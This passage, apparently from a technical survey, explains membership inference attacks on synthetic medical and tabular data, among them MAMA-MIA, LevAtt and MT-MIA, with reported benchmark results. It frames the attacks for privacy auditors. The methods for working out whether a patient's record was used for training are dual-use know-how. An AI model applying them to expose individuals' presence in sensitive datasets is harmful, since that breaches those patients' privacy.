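| Attack | Reference data? | Runs where it had the best AUC | Mean AUC, leakiest runs | Members caught at 10% false positives, leakiest runs |
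|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-LRA | yes | 38.6% | 0.589 | 21.1% |
| Nearest record, corrected by reference | yes | 12.0% | 0.570 | 17.1% |
| DOMIAS | yes | 10.0% | 0.546 | 14.0% |
| Nearest record | no | 9.0% | 0.579 | 17.5% |
| Count of nearby records | no | 4.2% | 0.548 | 13.4% |

Gen-LRA was the best single choice by a wide margin, but reference data didn't guarantee success. In the leakiest runs, the plain nearest-record attack beat DOMIAS and came close to Gen-LRA. Ward and colleagues attribute this to RealTabFormer, a generator that often produces near-exact copies and accounts for 42 of the 100 leakiest runs by AUC. In the simulation, near-exact copies left little need for a more sophisticated attack.

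The benchmark took its reference data from the same table as the training data, which is a closer match than most attackers could get. Even so, in about 60% of runs, Gen-LRA, which uses the reference data, was not the best attack. An auditor who has reference data should therefore also run the attacks that don't need it.

### What knowing the algorithm adds

An attacker who knows the algorithm can focus on the patterns that the generator copied from the real data. Golob, Pentyala and colleagues (2024) did this for generators built on marginals in *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data*. A marginal is a table of frequencies for a few columns, such as the share of patients in each combination of age band and tumour type. Such a generator selects some marginals, measures them on the real records, usually adds noise for differential privacy, and produces synthetic records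 that roughly match them.

Their attack, MAMA-MIA, starts by running the algorithm's selection step 50 times on random samples of reference data, to learn which marginals it tends to choose. For each of these marginals *F*, the attacker then compares how often the target's combination of values appears in the synthetic and reference data:

score(*x*) = Σ *w*_F × *P*_S(*F*(*x*)) / *P*_R(*F*(*x*))

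The weight *w*_F is the number of runs, out of 50, in which the algorithm chose that marginal. The attack applies DOMIAS to each marginal separately and gives more weight to those the generator is more likely to have chosen.

Golob and colleagues tested the attack on US demographic records, with 1,000 training records and ε = 10. They compared it with the best shadow-modelling attack in the TAPAS toolbox, for which they generated 4,000 synthetic datasets. The times are processor time for a full attack on 32 targets.

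| Generator | TAPAS: AUC | MAMA-MIA: AUC | TAPAS: time | MAMA-MIA: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MST | 0.599 | 0.614 | 1.78 days | 14 minutes |
| PrivBayes | 0.565 | 0.578 | 6.44 hours | 11 seconds |
| Private-GSD | 0.498 | 0.612 | 8.85 days | 6 minutes |

DOMIAS had the same reference data in these experiments but didn't use knowledge of the algorithm, and it did no better than guessing. So knowing the algorithm made the difference between an attack that failed and one that worked modestly. The main gain over TAPAS, which also uses knowledge of the algorithm, was speed. The two attacks' AUCs for MST and PrivBayes differ by far less than the variation between trials. Golob and colleagues note that the speed could also matter legally.

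The attacker in these experiments knew the exact settings and had about 200,000 reference records, including the training data. Removing the training records from the reference set made no noticeable difference, but using a small or poorly matched set might.

Larger gains came from attacking groups. In the 2023 SNAKE contest, which MAMA-MIA won, the targets were households of at least five people, and the training data included either all of a household's members or none. At ε = 10, MAMA-MIA scored 0.79 against MST and 0.71 against PrivBayes, where guessing scores 0.5. The runners-up scored 0.60 and 0.62. People in the same household resemble each other, so they have a stronger combined effect on the model. A hospital whose data include several members of the same families should test for group attacks.

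*TAMIS* (Andrey, Le Bars and Tommasi, 2025) reduces what the attacker needs to know. MST links the columns in a tree, where each link is a two-column marginal measured on the real data. The attacker computes the strength of the association between every pair of columns in the synthetic file and keeps the tree with the strongest links. This recovered the generator's tree exactly in all 50 repetitions at every privacy level, without knowing the generator's settings or running it. A hospital that announces it used MST therefore gains very little protection by keeping the settings secret. Against PrivBayes, the attacker still needed the settings and recovered only about half of the structure at weaker privacy levels.

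The attacker still needs reference data to compute the score, but no longer has to know how many targets are members. Against MST at ε = 10, TAMIS classified households correctly 64% of the time with or without that number. MAMA-MIA's accuracy was 63% with it and 58% without. Neither attack had significant success at ε = 1, so MAMA-MIA's contest scores of 0.61 and 0.65 at that ε may be partly due to luck.

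### An attacker with almost everything

Attackers in the MIDST contest had far more help. The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, invited attacks on diffusion models, neural networks that learn to turn random noise into realistic records step by step. Each model was trained on 20,000 records from a Czech bank's transaction table. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* reports more than 700 submissions from 71 participants. The organisers ranked submissions by the share of members they caught while wrongly flagging 10% of non-members, a rate at which random guessing would catch 10% of members.

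| Data | Winner with parameters | Winner without parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single table | 46% | 25% |
| Linked tables | 35% | 23% |

The same team won all four tracks. On single tables, access to the generator's parameters nearly doubled the share of members identified. Scores were lower on linked tables, which is odd because contestants could have ignored the extra tables. However, those tracks used a different generator, which may have leaked less.

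The contest labelled the tracks without parameters "black-box", but entrants had much more than synthetic data. For each type of generator, they received 30 shadow models with the complete training data, so they could study how membership showed up in the output of 30 nearly identical generators before attacking the real targets. The winning team used the parameters of these shadow models to develop its attack. The runner-up on single tables combined shadow-model predictions with DOMIAS and several measures of distance to the synthetic records.

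To match this, an outsider would need the bank's algorithm and settings, a large supply of similar transactions and enough computing power to train dozens of models. A rival bank might manage it, but an insurer with one synthetic file could not. The 25% is best read as a warning about well-equipped attackers. Even they could not tell how many of the candidates they flagged as members were correct without knowing how common members are among all the candidates.

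## Scoring a record by how close the samples come to it

An insurer with only one synthetic file and one applicant's record has none of the help that the MIDST contestants had, but it can still compare the two. If the generator memorised the applicant's record, some synthetic records should lie unusually close to it. The simplest attacks turn this closeness into a score. Each takes the *n* synthetic records *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and the target record *x*\*, and outputs one number, which should be higher for members. Below, *d* is the distance the attacker chooses.

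| Attack | Score | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Closest-record distance | minus the smallest *d*(*x*\*, *s*ᵢ) | One chance neighbour decides the result |
| Monte Carlo count | share of synthetic records with *d*(*x*\*, *s*ᵢ) ≤ *r* | A badly chosen radius *r* gives nearly everyone the same score |
| Kernel density | average height at *x*\* of bell curves centred on the synthetic records | Hard to tune when there are many columns |
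| GAN-Leaks, full black-box | minus the distance to the closest sample, as a stand-in for density | As for closest-record distance |

In *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019) proposed drawing many samples and counting how many land within *r* of the target, to estimate the probability that a fresh sample does.

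Chen and colleagues also began with a probability. They assumed that a record is more likely to be a member if the generator is more likely to produce it, and estimated how likely that is from *k* samples:

*p*(*x*\*) ≈ (1/*k*) × Σ exp(−*L*(*x*\*, *s*ᵢ))

*L* is again a distance. The exponential shrinks so quickly that the closest sample often supplies most of the sum, so GAN-Leaks keeps only that term. Adding the others made almost no difference in practice. For photographs, *L* combines pixel differences with a measure of how similar two images look. For medical records, it is the squared difference between entries, so GAN-Leaks ranks people in a table by their closest-record distance.

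### A table small enough to work by hand

Suppose a breast cancer file contains only six synthetic patients and three columns: age, sex and tumour size. The insurer wants to score a woman of 70 with a 20 mm tumour and a man of 38 with a 22 mm tumour. It calculates each person's distance from a synthetic patient as the difference in age divided by 10 years, plus the difference in tumour size divided by 10 mm, plus 1 if the sexes differ.

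| Synthetic patient | Age | Sex | Tumour (mm) | Distance to the woman | Distance to the man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69 | F | 22 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| B | 72 | F | 17 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| C | 74 | F | 24 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| D | 67 | F | 15 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| E | 51 | F | 31 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| F | 42 | M | 23 | 4.1 | 0.5 |

Patient A, for example, is one year and 2 mm away from the woman, which gives 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. This is the woman's smallest distance, so her closest-record score is −0.3. The man's is −0.5. For the Monte Carlo count, four of the six synthetic patients are within a radius of 1 of the woman and one is within that radius of the man, so the woman scores 0.67 and the man scores 0.17. Both attacks rate the woman as more likely to be a member.

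Suppose that the man was in the training data and the woman wasn't. Both attacks then wrongly favour the woman, because her neighbours only reflect how common her case is. Without patient F, the man's closest neighbour would be 3.2 away, so F is much stronger evidence about him than A is about her. But the insurer can't tell from the synthetic file how rare such men are, because the generator may have produced F by copying him.

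Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in photographs of faces. Their attack wrongly flagged simple pictures, which almost any generator can reproduce closely, and missed complicated ones that no generator reproduces well. To correct for this, they subtracted each target's distance to the output of a second generator, trained on separate data. On intensive-care records from 2,048 patients, this raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.84. The correction serves much the same purpose as the density ratio in DOMIAS, and both require reference data.

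The closest-record score may suffer less from this problem than the other scores. The count made the woman look four times as likely to be a member as the man, mainly because she had so many neighbours. The closest-record score uses only the nearest one, so the two patients received nearly the same score. In the GAN-Leaks sum, the closest synthetic patient contributes 88% of the man's total but only 32% of the woman's. Dropping the other terms therefore changes little for an isolated record but removes most of a common record's advantage.

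### Choices that can reverse the result

Which record looks more likely to be a member can depend on how the columns are scaled. If the insurer divides the difference in tumour size by 2 mm instead of 10 mm, the woman's closest distance becomes 1.1 and the man's becomes 0.9, so the man now looks more likely to be a member. Attackers usually rescale each column by its spread, but one extreme value can make a column's range so wide that ordinary differences in it barely affect the distance.

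An auditor should compute the scales from the synthetic file, as Ward and colleagues do in *Synth-MIA* when there is no reference data. Scales computed from the training records would let the attack use information that an outsider doesn't have.

**Encoding categories.** The usual method, one-hot encoding, gives each category its own column of zeros and ones, so any two different categories are √2 apart in straight-line distance. With many categorical columns, these gaps can easily outweigh small differences in age or blood results. Numbering the categories avoids the extra columns but makes tumour type 1 look closer to type 2 than to type 9 for no medical reason. Ward and colleagues use one-hot encoding for their distance attacks but number the categories for kernel density estimation, to help the estimator converge.

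Tables with only categorical columns have another problem, because very few distances are possible. In *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators*, Pathak, Basak and Jana (2026) used a census table with 17 such columns and more than half a million people, and found only 7 to 14 different closest-record distances, depending on the generator. Many people therefore have the same score, and an attacker can't pick out a small group with exceptionally high scores.

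**Distance measure and radius.** Hilprecht and colleagues tested different distance measures and radii on a variational autoencoder, a neural generator that learns to compress and rebuild records. They trained it on 6,000 images of handwritten digits and drew a million samples. The attacker received two groups of 100 images and had to identify which came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attacker compared images either by the directions of their edges or by 40 numbers that summarise the main ways the images vary.

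| Radius | Correct, comparing edges | Correct, comparing summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest distance | 83.5% | 99.8% |
| Nearest 0.01% of all distances | 82.3% | 91.8% |
| Nearest 0.1% | 71.8% | 95.5% |
| Nearest 1% | 54.0% | 58.5% |

Too large a radius made the attack ineffective under either measure. Similarly, a radius of 5 in the toy table would include all six synthetic patients for both targets, while a radius of 0.2 would include none.

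Identifying a group of 100 is much easier than judging one person, because small differences add up across the group. With the best settings in the table, the attacker sorted individual images correctly only about 60% of the time.

The rule that worked best sets the radius at the median of the targets' closest-record distances, so exactly half of the targets have any sample within it. In these tests, the attacker names the top half as members, and these are the same people it would have named from closest-record distance alone. This suggests that the simpler attack would have done just as well as counting the samples within this radius.

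These rules also depend on having many targets. With a single applicant, the median closest distance is her own, so her count always includes at least one record. A radius that covers the smallest 0.1% of distances always gives her a score of 0.1%. The insurer would have to set the radius another way, perhaps from the distances between the synthetic records.

Kernel density estimation replaces the sharp radius with a bell curve, whose width, called the bandwidth, controls how quickly a sample's weight declines with distance. Distant samples outweigh close ones if the curve is too wide, and the estimate is nearly zero almost everywhere if it is too narrow. Hilprecht and colleagues found that this attack did no better than guessing on their images, and concluded that the attacker should ignore distant samples.

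Kernel density does better on tables. Ward and colleagues ranked ten attacks (1 is best) on each synthetic dataset in their benchmark of 48 real tables. By AUC, closest-record distance had an average rank of 4.9, kernel density 5.8, the Monte Carlo count 6.0, and a count of neighbours within a fixed radius 6.5. The ranks varied widely between runs. Kernel density was slightly better than closest-record distance at identifying members with no false positives. The fixed-radius attack used a radius of 1.0 for every table, though the tables had from five to about eighty columns, which may explain why it ranked worst of these four.

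A tight radius needs many samples, because otherwise nearly everyone's count is zero. In the tests by Hilprecht and colleagues, accuracy with the 1% radius stopped improving at about 10,000 samples, while accuracy with the 0.1% radius was still rising at a million. If the insurer has only the published file, it may have to use a looser radius or closest-record distance.

Drawing more samples has limited benefit if the generator has memorised little. Chen and colleagues used their corrected score to attack a generator trained on 20,000 photographs of faces. Increasing the number of samples from 64 to 100,000 raised the AUC only from 0.51 to 0.55.

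Training set size made a much bigger difference. For one generator fitted to intensive-care records, the uncorrected attack had an AUC of 0.98 with 64 patients, 0.81 with 1,024 and 0.52 with 8,192. For another generator, MedGAN, the AUC was already down to 0.52 with 1,024 patients. The hospital should therefore worry more about a small study of a rare cancer than about its full patient register, although a rare patient in the register may still be exposed.

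### Turning the distance into a probability

The insurer can't tell from a distance of 0.3 alone how likely it is that the woman was a member. Pathak and colleagues convert distances into probabilities, but their method needs real records as well as samples. They fit one smooth curve to the closest-record distances of members and another to those of non-members. The probability of membership at distance *d* is the height of the members' curve divided by the combined height of both, assuming that half of the candidates are members. This method differs from kernel density at the target because its curves describe a single column of distances rather than the records themselves.

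The version intended for auditors uses known members and held-out records. The other version is meant to imitate an outsider who has a pool of real records from the same population but doesn't know which were members. It labels records within some distance of the samples as members and the rest as non-members. In the experiments, half of the pool was the generator's training data. Few outsiders could assemble such a pool, so neither version is a sample-only attack.

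The outsider's version also can't improve the ranking, because its probability falls steadily as the distance grows, which puts people in the same order as closest-record distance. Pathak and colleagues report that it beats a simple distance cut-off on the F1 score, which combines the share of members caught with the share of people labelled members who really are. But the advantage is clearest at loose thresholds, where the F1 score approaches 0.67, the score an attacker would get by calling everyone a member.

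### Copied digits and LevAtt

All the attacks above treat a record as a point in space. Some newer generators use large language models, which write a row as text, a few characters at a time. Such a model can copy a string of digits from a real record, change one of them, and produce a row that is numerically far from the original. Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Tables Leak*, designed an attack called LevAtt to find these copies. It works as follows:

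1. Write the target and every synthetic row as text, with the same column order, separators and number of decimal places.
2. For each synthetic row, find its Levenshtein or edit distance from the target, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other.
3. Take the smallest of these distances and put a minus sign in front. This is the score.

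Suppose a patient's blood marker is 1048.37 and her weight is 71.25 kg. These rows are invented.

| Synthetic row | Difference in blood marker | Difference in weight | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9048.37, 71.25 | 8,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 1050.00, 71.00 | 1.63 | 0.25 | 6 |

Every numeric attack would treat the second row as the better match, even though many patients have values close to 1050 and 71, while a row that shares all but one of this patient's digits is unlikely to arise by chance. LevAtt has no reference data either, so a row of common categories and round numbers can still give it a misleading result. Long, precise numbers reduce this problem because they rarely match by chance.

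#### Generators that see real rows in the prompt

A hospital could paste real patients' rows into a language model's prompt and ask for more rows like them. The model isn't trained on the patients, so a "member" here is someone whose row was in the prompt. Ward and colleagues tested this setup on 35 public tables. They put 32, 64 or 128 real rows in the prompt and generated the same number of synthetic rows. They then tested whether attacks on the synthetic rows could distinguish the prompt rows from an equal number of held-out rows. They planned three repetitions for each table and prompt size, or 315 runs per model, but LLaMA failed on five of the tables and TabPFN-v2 on one.

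| Model | Mean AUC, all runs | Members caught with no false accusations | Mean AUC, 20 leakiest runs | Members caught with no false accusations, leakiest runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 8% | 0.97 | 64% |
| TabPFN-v2 | 0.58 | 4% | 0.97 | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.54 | under 1% | 0.60 | 1% |

LevAtt identified nearly everyone in the worst cases, although the averages look modest. Selecting the 20 highest results somewhat exaggerates the leakage, particularly since some runs had only 32 members. Luck could produce a figure like GPT-4o-mini's 0.60, but not 0.97. LLaMA and GPT-4o-mini were explicitly prompted for diverse rows, so a hospital can't rely on that instruction to prevent copying. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

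Shorter prompts leaked more. LLaMA's mean AUC was 0.67 with 32 rows and 0.60 with 128. Ward and colleagues also conclude that larger models leak more, but three models are too few to show this, and TabPFN-v2 leaked more than GPT-4o-mini even though they say it is probably smaller.

#### Why the numeric attacks missed it

When TabPFN-v2 was given 128 rows from a table of baseball statistics, LevAtt separated members from non-members perfectly, but closest-record distance, the Monte Carlo count and kernel density all failed to detect the leak. Across the runs, the results of these three attacks correlated almost perfectly with each other and much less with LevAtt's, so an auditor who runs all three and finds nothing has learned little more than from running one.

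LLaMA and GPT-4o-mini write numbers as text, so copied digits are a natural explanation in their case. TabPFN-v2 was pretrained on tables and received numbers as numeric values. It may instead have reproduced exact values in some columns while varying others. The varied columns would make the row numerically distant, but the exact values would still match digit for digit. If so, LevAtt is worth running on any generator that might repeat exact values, even one that doesn't produce text.

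#### Fine-tuned and conventional generators

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on the private table. Ward and colleagues tested several fine-tuned generators on five tables, each time producing as many synthetic rows as training records. RealTabFormer leaked the most, with AUCs from 0.59 to 0.70, and LevAtt identified between 17% and 35% of its members while wrongly flagging 10% of non-members. The other fine-tuned models without differential privacy had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.59, except for a Qwen model on a diabetes table, which had an AUC of 0.64.

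RealTabFormer's training includes a safeguard based on numeric closest-record distance, which evidently didn't prevent this leak. The underlying language model doesn't explain the result, since another generator, GReaT, is also based on GPT-2 and its AUC never exceeded 0.58. By default, however, RealTabFormer may pass over the training data up to 1,000 times, compared with 100 for GReaT.

The length of the numbers matters too. In a test on artificial tables, adding columns of roughly ten-digit numbers before training RealTabFormer made LevAtt more accurate, until its accuracy levelled off at about 100 digits per row. A hospital table with long identifiers, exact timestamps and unrounded laboratory values would give the model more digits to copy than one with age bands and tumour stages.

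LevAtt did about as well as random guessing on CTGAN and TVAE, two neural generators that produce a row's values directly rather than as text. Its AUCs were between 0.48 and 0.51. These generators didn't leak in the way LevAtt detects, but that doesn't make them safe, since DOMIAS has succeeded against TVAE.

LevAtt can also miss a copy because of formatting. If the real table contains 17.5 and the generator writes 17.500, the edit distance rises by two although the value is identical. An auditor should therefore first convert every number to a standard form, in the same way for training and held-out records. If only the training records had passed through software that changed their decimal places, LevAtt could separate the two groups by their formatting, and the auditor would mistake this for memorisation.

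## Training a local model on the samples

The distance scores compare a target record with the samples directly. An attacker can instead train a surrogate model on the samples and measure how it responds to the record. The surrogate stands in for the generator, whose parameters the attacker can't see. It may pick up patterns that a hand-chosen distance misses, and it gives a graded score for any record. However, it can't add evidence about the training data beyond what the samples contain.

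### LOGAN, the first attempt

Hayes and colleagues based LOGAN, their 2017 attack, on generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. One generates artificial records, and the other, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. In the version without auxiliary data, the attacker has no real training records to show the discriminator, so it uses the target generator's samples in their place:

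1. Draw samples from the target generator.
2. Train a local GAN, labelling these samples "real" and the local generator's output "fake".
3. Run every record on the list of suspects through the local discriminator, which returns a number between 0 and 1 for how "real" the record looks.
4. Sort the suspects by this number and name the top *n* as members, where *n* is the size of the training set.

Some standard GAN theory helps to explain why this might work. Write *p*_Φ(*x*) for how densely the target generator's samples lie around a record *x*, and *p*_L(*x*) for the same density in the local generator's output. The best possible discriminator then returns

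*D*(*x*) = *p*_Φ(*x*) / [*p*_Φ(*x*) + *p*_L(*x*)].

The score is high where the target generator produces more records than the local one. If the target generator memorised a patient's record, its output has a narrow peak around that record. A local generator that has learned only the broad patterns will miss the peak, so it plays much the same role as the reference data in DOMIAS.

It is a poor substitute, though, because the local generator can also miss a peak that exists in the real population, and the attacker can't tell the two cases apart. van Breugel and colleagues make this objection to all attacks that rely on samples alone. If the local generator became a perfect copy of the target, *D*(*x*) would be 0.5 for everyone and the attack would fail.

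Hayes and colleagues tested LOGAN on photographs of faces, CIFAR-10 (small pictures of animals and vehicles) and retina scans from a diabetes screening dataset. For the first two, they trained the target generator on a random tenth of the images and used the whole collection as candidates for membership. The table gives the share of images named as members that really were members.

| Images | Guessing | Samples only | Some members and non-members known | Full parameters |
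|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 10% | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 37% | 58% | 100% |
| Retina scans | 20% | 22% | 81% | 95% |

With samples alone, the attack did well on the first two collections and barely beat guessing on the medical one. The results in the fourth column are much higher, but there the attacker already knew 30% of the members and 30% of the non-members. For the faces, this was about 400 members and 3,600 non-members. If the known members were still among the records being tested, the attacker could have named them, run the original attack on everyone else and been right about 58% of the time. That would account for nearly all of the apparent improvement on faces.

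The jump on retina scans probably has a different cause. The members were the scans with more serious disease, about a fifth of the collection, so the non-members were evidently scans of healthier eyes. An attacker with labelled examples of both could score well by learning to recognise disease, without detecting any memorisation.

The attack's advantage over random guessing shrank as the share of members in the list grew, and was negligible at 90%. Hayes and colleagues suggest that a few training records are inherently hard to detect. But part of the decline occurs because random guesses from a list that is 90% members are already right 90% of the time, which leaves little room for improvement.

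The last column is also a misleading measure of what the surrogate missed. With access to the full parameters, the attacker used the target GAN's own discriminator, which was trained directly on the training images. The discriminator may have memorized details that never reached the generator, and no attack on the samples could recover those details.

LOGAN also needed a lot of samples. Its best results came after 50,000 training steps with 32 samples each, or 1.6 million in total. This took about 42 minutes and would have cost an estimated $2,352 at the prices cloud providers then charged for queries. An insurer with a published file of 10,000 rows would have to reuse each row 160 times, and its discriminator might memorise the file.

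These results are now mainly of historical interest because the targets were early image GANs. Newer toolkits still use the name "LOGAN", but often for a different attack. Van Breugel and colleagues use "LOGAN 0" for the version without reference data and "LOGAN D1" for a classifier that learns to separate synthetic records from reference records. In the original tests, a classifier like LOGAN D1 did no better than guessing when the attacker knew 20% of the non-members and no members.

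The attack called LOGAN in Ward and colleagues' *Synth-MIA* library also needs reference data. It had an average AUC rank of 6.4 among the ten attacks they compared, while a similar attack that replaces the GAN's discriminator with an ordinary classifier averaged 4.9. Neither figure is evidence about the version that uses only samples.

### Reading membership from reconstruction errors

Newer surrogate attacks use diffusion models. To train one, the owner takes a record *x*₀, mixes it with random noise ε and asks a neural network to work out what the noise was. The noisy record is

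*x*_t = √α_t · *x*₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε,

where α_t falls as the step *t* increases, so later steps contain more noise. The loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the network's prediction. It tends to be lower for records that the network saw in training, because removing the predicted noise brings back something close to the original record.

An attacker with the parameters can measure this loss directly. For the MIDST tracks without parameters, *Winning the MIDST Challenge* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) trained a new diffusion model on each synthetic table and measured the losses on that model. The paper calls this a shadow model, but it is a surrogate, since it learns from the target's output rather than from real records of known membership. The surrogate should also reconstruct members more accurately if they are well represented in the synthetic table.

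A single loss is an unreliable guide because it depends heavily on which random noise the attacker happens to add. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this on single-table models with full parameters:

| Method | AUC | Members caught at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| One noise draw | 0.670 | 25% |
| Best of 1,000 noise draws, chosen in hindsight | 0.726 | 36% |
| Small neural network combining 2,100 losses | 0.787 | 45% |

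The 2,100 losses come from 300 noise draws at each of seven steps. The small network learns which combinations of losses indicate membership, so it needs training examples from models whose members are known. Wu and colleagues used 20 of the contest's 30 practice generators for training and 10 for validation. An insurer with only one synthetic table could still train the surrogate and average its losses, but it would have no examples for training the small network.

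### Borrowing information from linked tables

The MIDST winners ignored the linked tables. Mahyar, Shafieinejad and colleagues (2026), in *FERMI*, looked for a way to use such tables even when the attacker has only one row about the target. Suppose the insurer knows the details of an applicant's tumour but has no other hospital records about her. From a breach at another hospital, it also has complete records of other patients, with their tumours linked to their personal details. FERMI uses the second dataset to get more out of the applicant's single row:

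1. Train shadow models on the auxiliary data, some on the tumour table alone and some on a merged table that adds the patients' personal details.
2. For each auxiliary record, collect the losses from both kinds of model.
3. Train a neural network, called the mapper, to predict the merged-table losses from the single-table losses.
4. Train a classifier to recognise members from the mapper's output.
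5. Collect the single-table losses for the applicant's row, pass them through the mapper and classify the result.

When the attacker cannot access the generator's parameters, they train surrogate diffusion models on the released synthetic data and use the losses from those models. Mahyar and colleagues tested this version of the attack on only one generator and dataset, TabDDPM fitted to Californian census records.

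| Attack | AUC | Members caught at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Single table | 0.687 | 35% |
| FERMI | 0.725 | 42% |
| Merged table | 0.755 | 50% |

The merged-table attack shows what the attacker could achieve with the target's linked details and a surrogate trained on merged data. FERMI achieved about half of that attack's gain. But FERMI's AUC gain of 0.038 is no larger than the standard deviation of its results across the five target models, and it comes from one dataset, so it is weak evidence that the method works reliably without access to the target model's parameters.

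The mapper can't create new information about the target, because its output depends only on the single-table losses. Mahyar and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the linked data help the classifier by arranging the existing information more usefully. In a check with full parameters, they trained the mapper to reproduce the single-table losses instead, and the attack did no better than one without a mapper, which supports their argument. In principle, a better classifier could achieve the same improvement without any linked data.

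Both diffusion attacks avoid using the generator's parameters, but they still require a great deal else.

| What the attacker has | Wu and colleagues | Mahyar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the target generator | One synthetic dataset | Synthetic tables |
| Other real records | Training data of 30 similar generators | Linked records from the same population, with no overlap with the training data |
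| Examples of known membership | From those 30 generators | From ten shadow models that the attacker trains |
| Generator's type and settings | Known | Assumed unknown, though the surrogates are also diffusion models |
| Information about the target | Its row in the main table | Its row in the main table |

*MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* reports that the winners used the 30 practice generators' parameters, training data and synthetic output, but Wu and colleagues list only the training data and synthetic output.

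Mahyar and colleagues also found that TabSyn, a generator that compresses records before applying diffusion to them, resisted their attacks. Even with full parameters and merged tables, the AUC stayed between 0.51 and 0.57. They attribute this to the compression step, which they suggest provides structural protection. But in Ward and colleagues' *Synth-MIA* benchmark, TabSyn had the second-highest average AUC of the nine generators, based on the most successful sample-based attack on each synthetic dataset. Its average was 0.569, compared with 0.548 for TabDDPM. The two studies used different datasets, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Still, a hospital shouldn't choose TabSyn for its privacy just because it resisted one kind of attack, since the generator may leak in ways that its diffusion losses don't show.

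### Treating a person as a set of linked rows

Some attackers know more than one row about their target. If the applicant has handed over her full medical history, the insurer can look for her whole pattern of tumours and treatments in the synthetic database. In *Finding Connections*, Ward and colleagues designed MT-MIA, an attack for this case. It represents a person as a graph in which each row is a point and each link between rows is a line. A patient with two tumours and nine treatments becomes a graph with 12 points, including one for the patient's own row.

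The surrogate is a graph neural network, which passes information between linked rows and condenses each person's graph into a list of numbers. The attacker trains it only on the synthetic database. To make the lists informative, the attacker trains the network to reconstruct from them each person's main row and the sum of the rows linked to it. The attacker then condenses the target's graph in the same way and measures the distance from its list to that of the closest synthetic person. In effect, this is closest-record distance computed on a learned description of the whole person instead of the raw columns.

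MT-MIA needs the synthetic database, its schema (how the tables link up) and the target's linked rows, but no reference data, shadow models or knowledge of the algorithm. It took about an hour for all of Ward and colleagues' runs. One of the generators they tested took 48 hours to train once on a high-end processor, so training shadow models for it would take a very long time.

#### The constructed example

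MT-MIA reached an AUC of 0.999 on the artificial database of customers and transactions. Each of the 1,000 members in that database had 100 transactions, and each non-member had exactly one. All other values came from the same bell-shaped distribution, and the synthetic customers reproduced the members' transaction pattern. Attacks that used only the customer row had no membership signal to detect, and adding one randomly chosen transaction didn't help. MT-MIA succeeded because a customer with 100 transactions has a very different graph from a customer with one.

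An attacker who simply counted the transactions would have done just as well. The advantage of MT-MIA is that the attacker doesn't have to specify the count as a feature in advance, which matters in a database with dozens of possible patterns.

However, the example doesn't show that the generator memorised anyone. In the membership game, members and non-members come from the same population, and here they don't. A generator that had learned only that customers make about 100 transactions would give the same result. Ward and colleagues say such a pattern might come from sampling bias or changes in the data over time. An auditor who found it in a real test should first check how the held-out records were chosen.

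#### Results on real databases

The tests on real data are more informative because Ward and colleagues drew the training and held-out people from the same database. They used Californian households and their residents, members of an airline loyalty scheme and their flight activity, and Airbnb users and their browsing sessions. In each test, they trained a generator on 1,000 people or households and compared MT-MIA with the best of three row-level attacks on the main table.

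| Generator | Database | AUC, best row-level attack | AUC, MT-MIA | Members caught at 1% false positives, row-level | Members caught at 1% false positives, MT-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClavaDDPM | California | 0.79 | 0.69 | 11% | 15% |
| ClavaDDPM | Airbnb | 0.79 | 0.80 | 6% | 9% |
| ClavaDDPM | Airline | 0.69 | 0.66 | 12% | 31% |
| RelDiff | California | 0.67 | 0.64 | 13% | 22% |
| RelDiff | Airbnb | 0.57 | 0.62 | 2% | 6% |
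| RelDiff | Airline | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1% | 1% |
| RealTabFormer | California | 0.57 | 0.52 | 2% | 2% |
| RealTabFormer | Airbnb | 0.58 | 0.58 | 2% | 2% |
| RealTabFormer | Airline | 0.54 | 0.51 | 5% | 3% |

MT-MIA is better than the row-level attacks at identifying a small group of members with high confidence, but it isn't better at ranking people in general. Its AUC was lower than theirs in six of the nine tests. Against RelDiff on the Californian data, it identified about 15% of the member households with no false positives, while the row-level attacks identified almost none. An auditor who looked only at the AUC would have concluded that the linked rows added nothing.

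On the airline data, RealTabFormer failed almost completely to reproduce how many activity records each member has, so MT-MIA had little structure to exploit. MT-MIA's low scores against it mean that the relationships between tables didn't leak much, but individual rows still might, as they did in the single-table tests.

Ward and colleagues then examined where the leak came from, using the best runs against ClavaDDPM. In the Californian data, the most revealing part of the surrogate's description was the part covering the linked residents, which alone identified 18% of members with no false accusations, compared with 3% for the full description. In the airline data, the part centred on the main row did best, identifying 36% compared with 16%. A real attacker wouldn't know which part to use, but an auditor can test both to help locate the leak. The auditor should then confirm the better one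 on a fresh run, because some of its advantage may be luck.

In linked data where no two patients share rows, an attacker who establishes that one treatment record was in the training data also learns that the patient and all her linked records were in it. Some databases contain shared rows, such as hospital entries that thousands of patients' records refer to. Recognising a hospital's row doesn't reveal whether any particular patient was in the training data, so the auditor has to decide which rows count as part of a person's data before running the test.

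### When the surrogate inherits the leak

A surrogate inherits a leak if the memorised record leaves a clear enough trace in the samples and the surrogate is detailed enough to reproduce it. Suppose the generator memorised a patient and produces near copies of her record, with a bell-shaped spread of width σ in each of *d* columns. If the surrogate blurs every column by a further width *h*, the height of the peak around her record is multiplied by

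(1 + *h*²/σ²)^(−*d*/2).

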